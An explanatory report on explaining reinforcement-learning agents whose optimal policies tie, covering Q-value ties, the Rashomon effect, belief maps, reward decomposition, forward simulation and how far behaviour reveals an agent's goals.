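# Explaining an agent's behaviour when many policies are equally optimal

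## What does it mean for several policies to be equally optimal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Such programs play backgammon, control robot arms and choose which advertisement a web page shows. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Engineers judge a policy by the total reward it collects.

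Many tasks have more than one optimal policy. If two routes across a city are the same length, we can't explain why a robot courier took one of them by saying it was shorter. Policies with the same score can also differ in what the courier is trying to do, what it expects on the way, and how it would behave if a street were closed, so knowing that its policy is optimal doesn't settle these questions either. How serious this problem is depends on what "equally optimal" means, and the definition is looser than it may seem.

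### States, returns and Q-values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for each state $s'$ that might come next. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A deterministic policy $\pi$ always picks the same action $\pi(s)$ in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random.

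The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Since the environment may be random, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs, so comparisons between policies use the expected return, which averages over the randomness.

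The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. This includes states that the agent never visits.

### Why the values are unique and the policy is not

All optimal policies share the same Q-values, written $Q^*$, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

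$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of doing as well as possible from wherever it leads.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, only one table of numbers can satisfy this equation. The standard reason is that the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two candidate tables (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015, *Increasing the Action Gap*). Suppose two tables both satisfied the equation, and let $d$ be the largest difference between matching entries. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves $\gamma$ times an average of differences between maxima, none of which can exceed $d$. So $d \le \gamma d$, which forces $d = 0$.

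To get a policy from the table, one picks an action with the largest Q-value in each state. The table is unique, but the policy may not be, because several actions can tie for the largest value. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) proves that in a finite task with discounting, a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it picks a highest-valued action in every state. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value in state $s$. If a policy always picks a highest-valued action, then $V^*$ solves the equation for the policy's own value. That equation has only one solution, so the policy's value is $V^*$. Conversely, a policy whose value is $V^*$ in every state must pick actions worth $V^*(s)$.

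An optimal policy can choose among the best actions in each state independently, so the number of optimal deterministic policies is the product, over all states, of the number of best actions in each. If any state has a tie for best action, there are also infinitely many optimal stochastic policies, because any mixture of best actions is optimal.

The condition $\gamma < 1$ matters because, without discounting, an agent can pick a highest-valued action at every step and never reach its goal. Murphy's survey gives the example of a small corridor where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal at one end. Without discounting, an agent in the middle cell loses nothing by stepping away from the goal, since it can always come back, so both directions have a Q-value of 1. A policy that steps away in the middle cell and steps back in the next one therefore always picks a highest-valued action,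 but it never arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving toward the goal is strictly better. A designer can therefore create or remove ties by changing $\gamma$ alone.

### A four-by-four grid

For example, an agent might have to cross a grid of sixteen cells from the top left corner to the bottom right. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Every move earns a reward of −1. There is no discounting, so the values are whole numbers. Leaving out discounting is safe here because a best action always brings the agent one step closer to the goal, so an agent that takes only best actions cannot go round in circles. Discounting would change the values but not the ties. The table shows the value $V^*$ of each cell and the best actions in it.

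| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −6 → ↓ | −5 → ↓ | −4 → ↓ | −3 ↓ |
| Row 2 | −5 → ↓ | −4 → ↓ | −3 → ↓ | −2 ↓ |
| Row 3 | −4 → ↓ | −3 → ↓ | −2 → ↓ | −1 ↓ |
| Row 4 | −3 → | −2 → | −1 → | goal |

Only "down" is best in the last column, and only "right" is best in the bottom row. Each of the other nine cells has two best actions, so there are $2^9 = 512$ optimal deterministic policies.

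An observer who watches the agent walk from corner to corner can see only 20 different paths, even though there are 512 optimal policies. A shortest path consists of three moves right and three moves down in some order, and there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ such orders. Several policies can produce the same path because a policy also assigns actions to cells that the path misses. Some paths are produced by more policies than others. The path that runs along the top edge and then down the side passes through three of the nine tied cells, so the other six are free and $2^6 = 64$ policies produce it. A path that stays inside the three-by-three block until it reaches the block's bottom-right cell passes through five tied cells, so only $2^4 = 16$ policies produce it. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every tie would therefore take the top-edge path with probability 1/8, rather than the 1/20 it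 would have if all paths were equally likely.

### Near-ties and the action gap

Now suppose that entering the cell in row 2, column 2 costs 1.01 instead of 1. Shortest paths enter it from the cell above or the cell to its left. In the cell above, moving right is still worth −5, but moving down is now worth −5.01. The same happens in the cell to the left, with the two moves swapped. The other seven ties remain, including the one in the starting corner, where either move can still lead to a route that avoids the changed cell. This leaves 128 optimal policies and 8 optimal paths. The 12 paths through the changed cell now cost 6.01.

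The usual measure here is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) credits the term to Farahmand (2011). The gap is 0 at an exact tie and 0.01 in the two affected cells. Lee uses a slightly different quantity, the distance from the best value to the best *non-optimal* one, which ignores actions tied for best. In the starting corner the action gap is 0, but Lee's distance is 1 because the best non-optimal move is bumping into a wall, which wastes a step.

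Lee's quantity gives a limit on estimation errors that guarantees an optimal choice. If every estimated Q-value is off by less than half the smallest such distance, the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. (An equal error in all the values does no harm, whatever its size, because it doesn't change their ranking.) In the original grid the smallest distance is 1, so the limit is 0.5. The surcharge hardly alters the task, but it reduces the smallest distance to 0.01 and the limit to 0.005, so the estimates have to be a hundred times more accurate for the same guarantee.

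*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes how a learner is more likely to confuse two actions when the action gap (the difference in their values) is small, but loses little by doing so. This is reassuring for someone who only cares about the score, but less so for someone who wants to explain the behaviour, because such a small difference in score puts almost no pressure on training to choose one action over the other.

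The action gap is also limited because it measures the loss from only a single departure from the best action. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either eat cake, for a reward of 1 and an even chance of permanently entering a bad state, or abstain, for a reward of 0. They set the value of the bad state so that abstaining is better by an action gap of $\epsilon$. An agent that eats once and then abstains loses $\epsilon$ in value, but one that eats at every opportunity loses $\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is close to twice as much when $\gamma$ is near 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticises the action gap for this reason and proposes a "policy gap" instead, which is the smallest difference in value, at a state, between a policy and any other policy that acts differently there. In the grid,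 no shortest path enters a cell twice, so this problem does not arise.

Exact ties come from rewards written by hand in round numbers, as most rewards are. The textbook's natural reward for chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, any two moves that both force a win are tied. For measured costs, such as fuel or travel time, exact ties can fairly be called a curiosity. They are also fragile, as the surcharge shows. A unique optimum is less so. For tasks scored by average reward, *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) shows that a policy which is the only optimal one remains so under small enough changes to the task. But a learner with imprecise estimates can hardly tell a gap of 0.01 from a gap of 0, so a small change that breaks the tie does not fix the explanation.

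### Three ways in which tied policies can differ

Some tied policies visibly act differently, such as those that take the twenty different paths across the grid. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that optimal policies can differ in the states they visit, the actions they take and the spread of their returns, even though their Q-values are identical. Suppose that one cell of the original grid also gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average reward is the same as before, so all 512 policies stay tied. But a route through that cell now returns −5 or −7, while a route around it always returns −6. A person might care a good deal about that difference, which the expected return leaves out.

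Other policies agree in training conditions and differ elsewhere. The 64 policies that follow the top edge produce identical records as long as the agent starts in the corner, but if it starts in row 3, some go right where others go down. All 64 still take a shortest route from there, because the definition of optimality covers every cell. Training seldom requires good actions in every cell. If the agent only ever starts in the corner, a policy gets a perfect score by taking the correct action in the six cells along its path, and it can take any action in the other nine. That makes $20 \times 4^9 = 5{,}242{,}880$ deterministic policies with a perfect score, and all but 512 of them fail to take a shortest route from some other starting cell. Sutton and Barto suspect something similar of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played with exceptional skill but may make bad decisions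 in a large fraction of all positions, since those positions never occur in games against experts.

For trained models in general, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of training data that favour a misleading shortcut, where one would expect every well-trained model to share the defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, models that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can behave differently once conditions change. Their experiments found such models in several fields.

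Policies can also choose the same action in every state but compute it differently. One program might store an arrow for each cell of the grid, while another might calculate the distance to the goal from each neighbouring cell and compare the results. If both programs produce the same arrows, running them from different starting cells will not distinguish them. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) imagine two policies that always choose the same action, although one relies most on the fuel level and the other on position.

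Some internal differences between policies are trivial. For example, reordering the units in a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, does not change what the network computes (Parikh, 2026, *Why are there many equally good models?*). A layer of $k$ units has $k!$ such orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. Saying that two policies work differently inside therefore means little without specifying which differences count.

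### The Rashomon effect and its causes

Statisticians met the same problem well before it came up for agents. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman used the term to mean that a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables to predict an outcome, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error, each implying a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that people who fit a model to learn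 how the data arose cannot determine from the data which model generated them.

Gross and colleagues use the term only for policies that are trained on the same data and behave identically but differ internally. This report uses Breiman's broader sense unless otherwise noted.

"About the same error" needs a number, and the Rashomon set supplies one. Parikh defines it as all models $f$ in a class whose loss $L(f)$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best loss $L^*$:

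$$\{\, f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

For policies, the shortfall in expected return replaces the loss. In the grid with the surcharge, a tolerance of 0 admits 128 deterministic policies. A tolerance of 0.01 admits all 512, because no shortest path incurs the surcharge more than once. The size of the set therefore depends on both the task and the chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

Parikh sorts the reasons so many good models exist into statistical, structural and procedural causes. The statistical causes are small samples and noise, which make it impossible to tell a slightly worse model from the best one. More data solves this problem, as Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) observed on five public datasets in *Can we Agree?*. They trained the best-performing models for each dataset on samples of increasing size and scored each input feature with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for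 a prediction among the features. The explanations varied widely below 128 examples, but with more data, explanations from different models increasingly matched on which features mattered. The models were regressions, decision trees and similar types, so the result does not establish whether the same holds for neural networks.

Structural causes lie in the problem itself. The error may have several equally low minima, or the data may lack a variable that would distinguish two explanations. Resolving this requires different data, such as from an experiment or a new measurement, or an extra assumption, rather than more data of the same kind. Procedural causes come from how people build the model: where training starts, when it stops, and which kinds of model they allow. In principle, a better algorithm or a wider class of models would help with these, but more data alone would not.

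Parikh writes about predictive models, but the same categories apply fairly well to the grid. Detecting a surcharge of 0.01 among random rewards with a standard deviation of 1 is a statistical problem, and it takes about ten thousand trials just to bring the typical error of an average down to 0.01. The exact ties are structural, since there is no difference to discover. The ambiguity among the 64 policies that share the top edge is also structural as long as every episode begins in the corner. A million more of those episodes would give no information about it, but a handful starting from other cells would. If a run stops early and leaves the agent on a path through the surcharged cell, even though it could have found a better one, the cause is procedural.

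These categories of causes overlap. Parikh grants that the causes interact and that it is hard to attribute a given case to one of them, and the paper cites the findings of D'Amour and colleagues under both the structural and the procedural heading. The word "procedural" can also cause confusion, because *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) follows an older usage in which "procedural multiplicity" means that models differ in their internal structure, which is unrelated to Parikh's procedural causes.

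### What an explanation can be asked for

Suppose somebody sees the agent step right from the starting corner of the original grid and asks why. One answer is that the agent's goal is to reach the far corner in as few moves as possible. Reinforcement learning expresses goals as rewards, so this answer amounts to a description of the reward. Another answer is that stepping right is expected to lead to the far corner in six moves, for a return of −6, which is the Q-value of that step.

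Both answers are correct, but they would have been just as correct if the agent had stepped down. If the question was "why right and not down?", it asks what caused the agent to choose one tied action over the other, and neither the reward nor the optimal Q-values can explain that. The program may list its actions in a fixed order and take the first of the highest-valued ones, or the choice may have depended on the random seed. The agent may also have happened to reach the goal along the top edge early in training and repeated that route ever since.

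One cell further on, with the surcharge in place, moving right is better than moving down by 0.01, so the true Q-values give a reason for choosing it. That reason played a part in the agent's choice only if the agent's own estimates were accurate enough to reflect so small a difference.

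## Can an agent's expectations be read off its learned values?

People who ask why an agent took an action often want to know what it expected to happen next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these "expected outcomes" as a separate family of explanations. An expected outcome can be a future state, a reward, a sequence of states and actions, or a probability, such as the chance of reaching the goal within eight steps.

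Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q-values from experience, stores one number for each action in each state and nothing about where the action leads. As *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, a trained agent does not explicitly reason about its future when it selects an action. In the grid, all it has learned about stepping right from the corner is that the step is worth −6. But the −6 came from futures the agent experienced in training, so one might hope to work backwards from the Q-values to those futures.

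### The value-ambiguity theorem

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that an agent's expectations cannot be read off its learned values. They want to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the states and actions the agent expects to follow. Their first theorem holds that if a task has several optimal policies, no post-hoc method (one that starts from the trained agent) can recover the intended outcome.

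The proof uses a short chain of states. At the start, the agent can choose between two actions that lead to different states but have the same Q-value, 2. Two agents could learn identical Q-values and still intend to take different actions. A procedure that takes only the Q-values as input must return the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

The argument is sound for that chain, but the theorem covers every task with several optimal policies, and one example can't prove that. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, read the proof as a single counterexample showing only that post-hoc explanation is not always possible. The reviewer added that even this weaker result would cast doubt on the usefulness of such explanations.

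The general claim is false, so the weaker reading is right. Suppose that either of two buttons opens a door. Pressing either one is optimal, so the task has more than one optimal policy, but the agent always walks through to the same room. The four-by-four grid is a less contrived example. Anyone with the Q-values and a map of the grid can tell that all 512 optimal policies go straight down from the top right corner. The Q-values fail to determine the future states only if the agent's path can reach a state where actions that lead to different places tie for the highest Q-value.

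People usually ask for an explanation after the agent has acted. Even in the original chain, if they have seen the first action and know where each action leads, only one future remains possible. The example therefore proves that we can't tell from Q-values which of two tied actions an agent will take, but it doesn't prove that we can't tell what the agent expects from the action it took.

### A tie one step later

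Moving the tie one step later closes this gap. Suppose a robot courier leaves a depot by the only road, which leads to a junction where it can take a bridge or a tunnel. If it takes the bridge, it delivers one parcel as it turns onto the bridge and another at the end of the road, each for a reward of 1. If it takes the tunnel, it makes a single delivery at the end, for a reward of 2. Every trip ends after three actions, so discounting can be left out.

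| State | Action | Reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | set off | 0 | 2 |
| Junction | take the bridge | 1 | 2 |
| Junction | take the tunnel | 0 | 2 |
| Bridge | drive on | 1 | 1 |
| Tunnel | drive on | 2 | 2 |

An observer who sees the courier set off can't tell what it expects to happen. "Set off" is the only action at the depot, so seeing it rules nothing out. A road map doesn't help either, because both roads are open and both are worth 2. So in this task the Q-values, the dynamics and the observed action together don't determine the courier's expected future, which is the result the original proof needed.

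The result also depends on hiding the courier's tie-breaking rule. A working program has to choose an action at the junction. If its code takes the first of the highest-valued actions and lists the bridge first, anyone who reads or runs the code can find out that the courier will cross the bridge. The finished policy includes this rule, so it contains information that the Q-values lack.

### Belief maps

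Yau and colleagues propose collecting the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a belief map $H(s,a)$, which has one entry for every pair of a state and an action in the task. Each entry estimates how often the agent will take that action in that state after starting with $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted. The belief maps take much more memory than the Q-values. In the grid, which has 15 cells to move from and four moves in each, Q-learning stores 60 numbers, while the belief maps need $60^2 = 3{,}600$.

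After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way toward a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The belief map changes in the same way:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

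Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 at the pair $(s,a)$ and 0 everywhere else. The belief map's update has the same form as Q-learning's, but it adds one visit instead of the reward just received, and the discounted map of the best next action instead of that action's discounted value.

With $\alpha = 1$, the courier's map for "set off" is complete after three trips across the bridge. After one trip, the map contains only the step out of the depot, and the Q-value is still 0. After two, it also contains the turn onto the bridge, and the Q-value is 1. After three, it contains the whole trip, and the Q-value is 2.

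In this example the map and the Q-value agree at every stage. If one multiplies each entry of the map by the reward for that pair and adds up the products, the total equals the Q-value:

$$\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} H(s,a)[\tilde s,\tilde a]\; R(\tilde s,\tilde a) = Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues call this consistency, and their second theorem proves that it always holds if both tables start at zero. Both sides of the equation are then 0 at first. In each update, the new visit times its reward gives $r$, and the next action's map times the rewards gives that action's Q-value, because the two agreed before the update. Both sides therefore change by the same amount. The proof requires a fixed reward for each pair. In blackjack, the same decision can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for a win, a loss, a draw and going bust.

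Much of this idea is older than Yau and colleagues' paper. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the successor representation, a table of how often an agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of the starting state, as with belief maps. The table depends heavily on the policy. In one example from *Predictive representations*, switching from a random policy to the optimal one raises the expected discounted visits to a state on the shortest path to the goal from 0.16 to 0.66, and lowers those to a state off that path to 0. Yau and colleagues' version also counts actions, and it is learned alongside the Q-values it is meant to explain.

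### Two maps for the same Q-value

Consistency does not guarantee that a belief map shows what the agent expects, because the courier's Q-value of 2 for "set off" allows at least two maps. One results from training that always breaks the tie at the junction in favour of the bridge, and the other from training that always favours the tunnel.

| State and action | Reward | Visits, bridge rule | Visits, tunnel rule |
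|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, set off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Junction, take the bridge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Junction, take the tunnel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge, drive on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tunnel, drive on | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum of visits × reward** | | **2** | **2** |

Both maps satisfy the condition, and so does their average, which shows each road with probability one half. A map whose only entry is one visit to the tunnel also satisfies it, as if the courier had appeared there without leaving the depot. A map that fails the condition is faulty, but 
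satisfying it doesn't show that a map is correct, because the condition is a single equation for five unknown numbers and puts no limit on visits that earn no reward.

The case for trusting a belief map must therefore rest on the update rule, but ties cause trouble there too. Q-learning updates the Q-value of "set off" using only the maximum Q-value at the junction, which is 2 whichever of the two tied actions is chosen. Updating the belief map requires choosing one of those actions, so the programmer must add a tie-breaking rule that isn't needed to update the Q-values.

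Suppose the code for the map always takes the first action in the list, the bridge, while the courier in use tosses a coin at the junction. The map will show a trip across the bridge, the Q-values will be exactly right and the consistency condition will hold, but the courier will take the tunnel half the time. A similar mismatch can arise if the agent's preferred action changes late in training and the map has not been updated enough to reflect the change. If the same rule for choosing actions applies in training and in use, and training runs for long enough, the map describes what the courier will do.

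Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how to check that belief maps show an agent's intent. The reviewer suggested designing an agent whose intent is known beforehand, or using what a map shows to change the agent's behaviour. The courier is a very small version of the first test, since its designer chooses the tie-breaking rule and can compare the map with it.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues demonstrated belief maps on three small standard tasks. In blackjack, the agent sees its own total and one of the dealer's cards and decides whether to take another card. The maps show which totals it expects to reach. They also correctly show the dealer's visible card staying the same throughout the hand.

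In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Position and angle vary continuously, so representing them in a table requires dividing them into cells. A deep network produced fuzzier maps than a table in this task, and Yau and colleagues could only suggest possible reasons, such as a low learning rate or poor stored experience.

In the taxi task, the agent drives around a small grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. The maps show the route it expects to take. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another shows where the two routes would differ.

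The most informative example is a blackjack agent deliberately trained on a small, biased set of recorded hands. Its belief map shows that the agent expects taking a card on 15 to always lead to 20. Simulating the real game with the finished policy would not reveal this bias in the training data, because the simulation shows the true spread of totals.

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) objected that the paper does not make clear at the outset that its method assumes such a mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment, and asked for experiments showing that the mismatch occurs in the real world. One reviewer accepted that people can engineer such cases and thought they probably arise in realistic settings too, but wanted evidence. This seems fair, because if the training data are representative and the tie-breaking rules match, running the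 finished policy gives much the same information as the belief map with far less effort.

The guarantee of consistency also applies only to tables, where an update changes only one entry. In a deep network, all states share the same weights, so an update for one state also shifts the outputs for others, and the errors in $Q$ and $H$ need not match. Yau and colleagues also train belief maps with deep networks, but those maps are estimates with no proof of consistency. The method also requires a list of every possible state. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gives this as a reason it has worked only on toy problems.

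### Splitting the Q-value by time

One way to avoid listing all the states is to predict rewards instead. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called Temporal Reward Decomposition. Its network outputs $N+1$ numbers for each action, instead of the usual single Q-value: the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, and the total for all later steps. These numbers add up to the Q-value but can't be recovered from it alone.

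In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The discounted rewards at each step are clearly different: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down.

For the courier, the method would give 0, 1, 1 if training had resolved the tie in favour of the bridge, and 0, 0, 2 if it had favoured the tunnel. The lists differ only because the two roads give their rewards at different times. If the bridge also gave its whole reward of 2 at the end, both lists would be 0, 0, 2, but the belief maps would still differ. The training rule also builds each target from a single best next action, so the programmer again has to choose between tied actions.

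The method needs the agent's network and a lot of further training. Towers and colleagues started from published agents for Atari video games and trained a new "student" network for each. Training took a million steps on the original agent's stored experience and another four million steps of play, with a penalty for departing from the original agent's choices. In one set of runs, the students scored 399 against the original's 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman. The explanation describes the student's expectations, which may differ from the original agent's even when their scores are similar. The student may also choose differently when actions are nearly tied, because the penalty discourages such departures but does not prevent them.

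People also find lists of future rewards hard to use. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents on four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to identify the goal. With a chart and a written summary of the next 40 expected rewards, people were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement came from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than guessing. People did best, at 53.0%, with videos of what the agent had done in similar situations during training.

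### Running the finished policy

Other methods start from a finished policy and predict what will happen when the agent follows it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely user-chosen events, such as "the taxi refuels", are at each future step. A separate learner makes these estimates from new experience of the environment. The learner can treat the policy as a black box, as long as it can query which action the policy would take in a given state.

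They tested this on a taxi with limited fuel that has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. When the taxi starts with 10 units of fuel, the explanation gives a high probability that it will pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, the taxi will probably refuel first and drop the passenger off only after step 20. The two Q-values alone would not show this change of plan.

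The explanations took more training than the policy itself, with 5 million steps for each event's learner compared with 500,000 for the policy. The average squared errors were tiny, mostly around 0.0001, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors in the predicted probabilities averaged up to 0.28 for actions the policy chooses and 0.78 for actions it doesn't, so an individual explanation can still be badly wrong.

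Forward simulation is more direct. It runs the policy in a model of the environment and records what happens. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version, in which the user can ask why the agent did not act differently, for example by going right until it hit a wall and then up. The program raises the values of the actions in the question so that the agent would choose them, and lets the change fade with distance from the current state. It then simulates the original and altered policies and reports how their consequences differ. In a survey of 82 people, most preferred explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action, although the task was so simple that a single action may have needed no explanation.

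For the courier, such a comparison would show a return of 2 for both the bridge and the tunnel, so it would not explain the choice between them.

To keep the explanation short, van der Waa and colleagues follow only the most probable outcome at each step. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can miss much of what might happen. In their taxi example, the most probable outcome of every move is that the taxi gets through, so the explanation would show a trip without traffic. Over ten moves, the chance of such a trip is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) instead samples many possible futures and arranges them in a tree, with theoretical guarantees that the tree faithfully reflects the policy. The method also works for agents that learn a policy directly.

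In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language models to answer questions about a trained controller for water tanks. They chose forward simulation because it needs no retraining, but they concede that a simulator may not be available in real applications.

| Method | What it needs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Access to the training run and a list of all states | The future states and actions that training recorded behind each Q-value |
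| Temporal Reward Decomposition | The agent's network and further training | The future rewards that the retrained agent has learned to predict |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | Answers from the finished policy and new experience of the environment | The chance of each chosen event if this policy runs |
| Forward simulation | Answers from the finished policy and a model of the environment | The states that this policy reaches in the model |

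Both methods that run the finished policy use its actual tie-breaking rule, so they would describe the courier correctly even if it broke ties at random. But their predictions are those of an outside observer, who may use different information from the agent, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out. In its example, an agent follows the directions on road signs and ignores the distances, while an observer can use the distances to predict the agent's return. Likewise, a simulation of real blackjack uses the true odds, which the badly trained agent never learned.

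However, this limit depends on where the model of the environment comes from. Van der Waa and colleagues allow for a model learned from data. A model learned from the same small, biased set of blackjack hands would also predict that every 15 becomes a 20, so forward simulation would reproduce the agent's false belief. A developer who has kept the training data can therefore recover much of what a belief map would have recorded, without having planned for it during training. But the simulation would still break ties by the finished policy's rule, so it could not show which of the tied actions the training updates had used.

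## How much of an agent's goal does optimal behaviour reveal?

Running a finished policy shows what an agent will do, and a belief map records what its training led it to expect, but neither shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Anyone who didn't write the reward has to infer the goal from behaviour. This inference is difficult when several options are equally optimal, even if there is only one choice to explain.

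### Picking and choosing

"Picking and Choosing" (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes two ways of taking an option. A person *chooses* when a difference in preference determines which option they take, and *picks* when they have no such preference but take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of sweets that all look the same to you, from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet, but no reason to take this sweet rather than the one next to it. Symmetrical preferences make this a case of picking, even when the stakes are high, as when a person has to take one of two identical parachutes.

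If you like two sweets equally, your preferences can explain why you took one rather than nothing, but not why you took this one rather than that one. Leibniz concluded that choosing between absolutely indifferent things is impossible, since a choice must have some reason. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) examines several ways of avoiding the problem. Saying that the person was indifferent does not help, because indifference may come before an action but cannot prompt it. Another suggestion is that something about the situation, such as one option catching the eye, decides which is taken. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing.

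That objection seems to go too far. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes reasons from causes, and sunlight falling on one tin of soup can cause a shopper to reach for it without making it any better than the others. Similarly, the order of the roads in the robot courier's code can cause it to take the bridge, even though the bridge is no better than the tunnel. So "Why A rather than B?" can have a causal answer even when it has no answer in terms of goals. Someone who only sees the courier turn onto the bridge doesn't know whether its goals explain the choice.

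### Testing for indifference

Economists usually assume that a person has complete preferences, meaning that they can compare any two options. Danan (2005) notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that even under this assumption, choosing $x$ when $y$ is available shows only a weak preference. The person considers $x$ at least as good as $y$, and may consider them equal.

Watching an agent make the same choice many times does not always show whether it is indifferent or has a strict preference. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) say that indifference can account for a person's varying choices if there is a ranking under which they sometimes choose each of the best options and never choose any other. A person who chooses $x$ over $y$ 99 times in 100 passes this test, but it seems more likely that they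 prefer $x$ and occasionally choose $y$ by mistake. The test can also miss indifference. If the courier is indifferent but always takes the first road on its list, it will cross the bridge every time, just as it would if it strictly preferred the bridge.

A better test is to improve the option the agent didn't take. Suppose the observer can add a small reward to the tunnel, and the courier knows about the change and acts on it.

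| True value of the bridge | True value of the tunnel | Tunnel + 0.01 | Tunnel + 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | switches | switches |
| 2.005 | 2 | switches | switches |
| 2.5 | 2 | stays on the bridge | switches |

If the courier switches after an improvement of 0.01, the original difference was at most 0.01. By trying different amounts, the observer can measure the courier's action gap at the junction. The test cannot prove an exact tie, because a gap of 0.005 gives the same result as no gap. It also fails on a courier that has stopped learning, because that courier's stored Q-value for the tunnel stays at 2 whatever anyone adds to the real reward, so it keeps crossing the bridge in all three cases.

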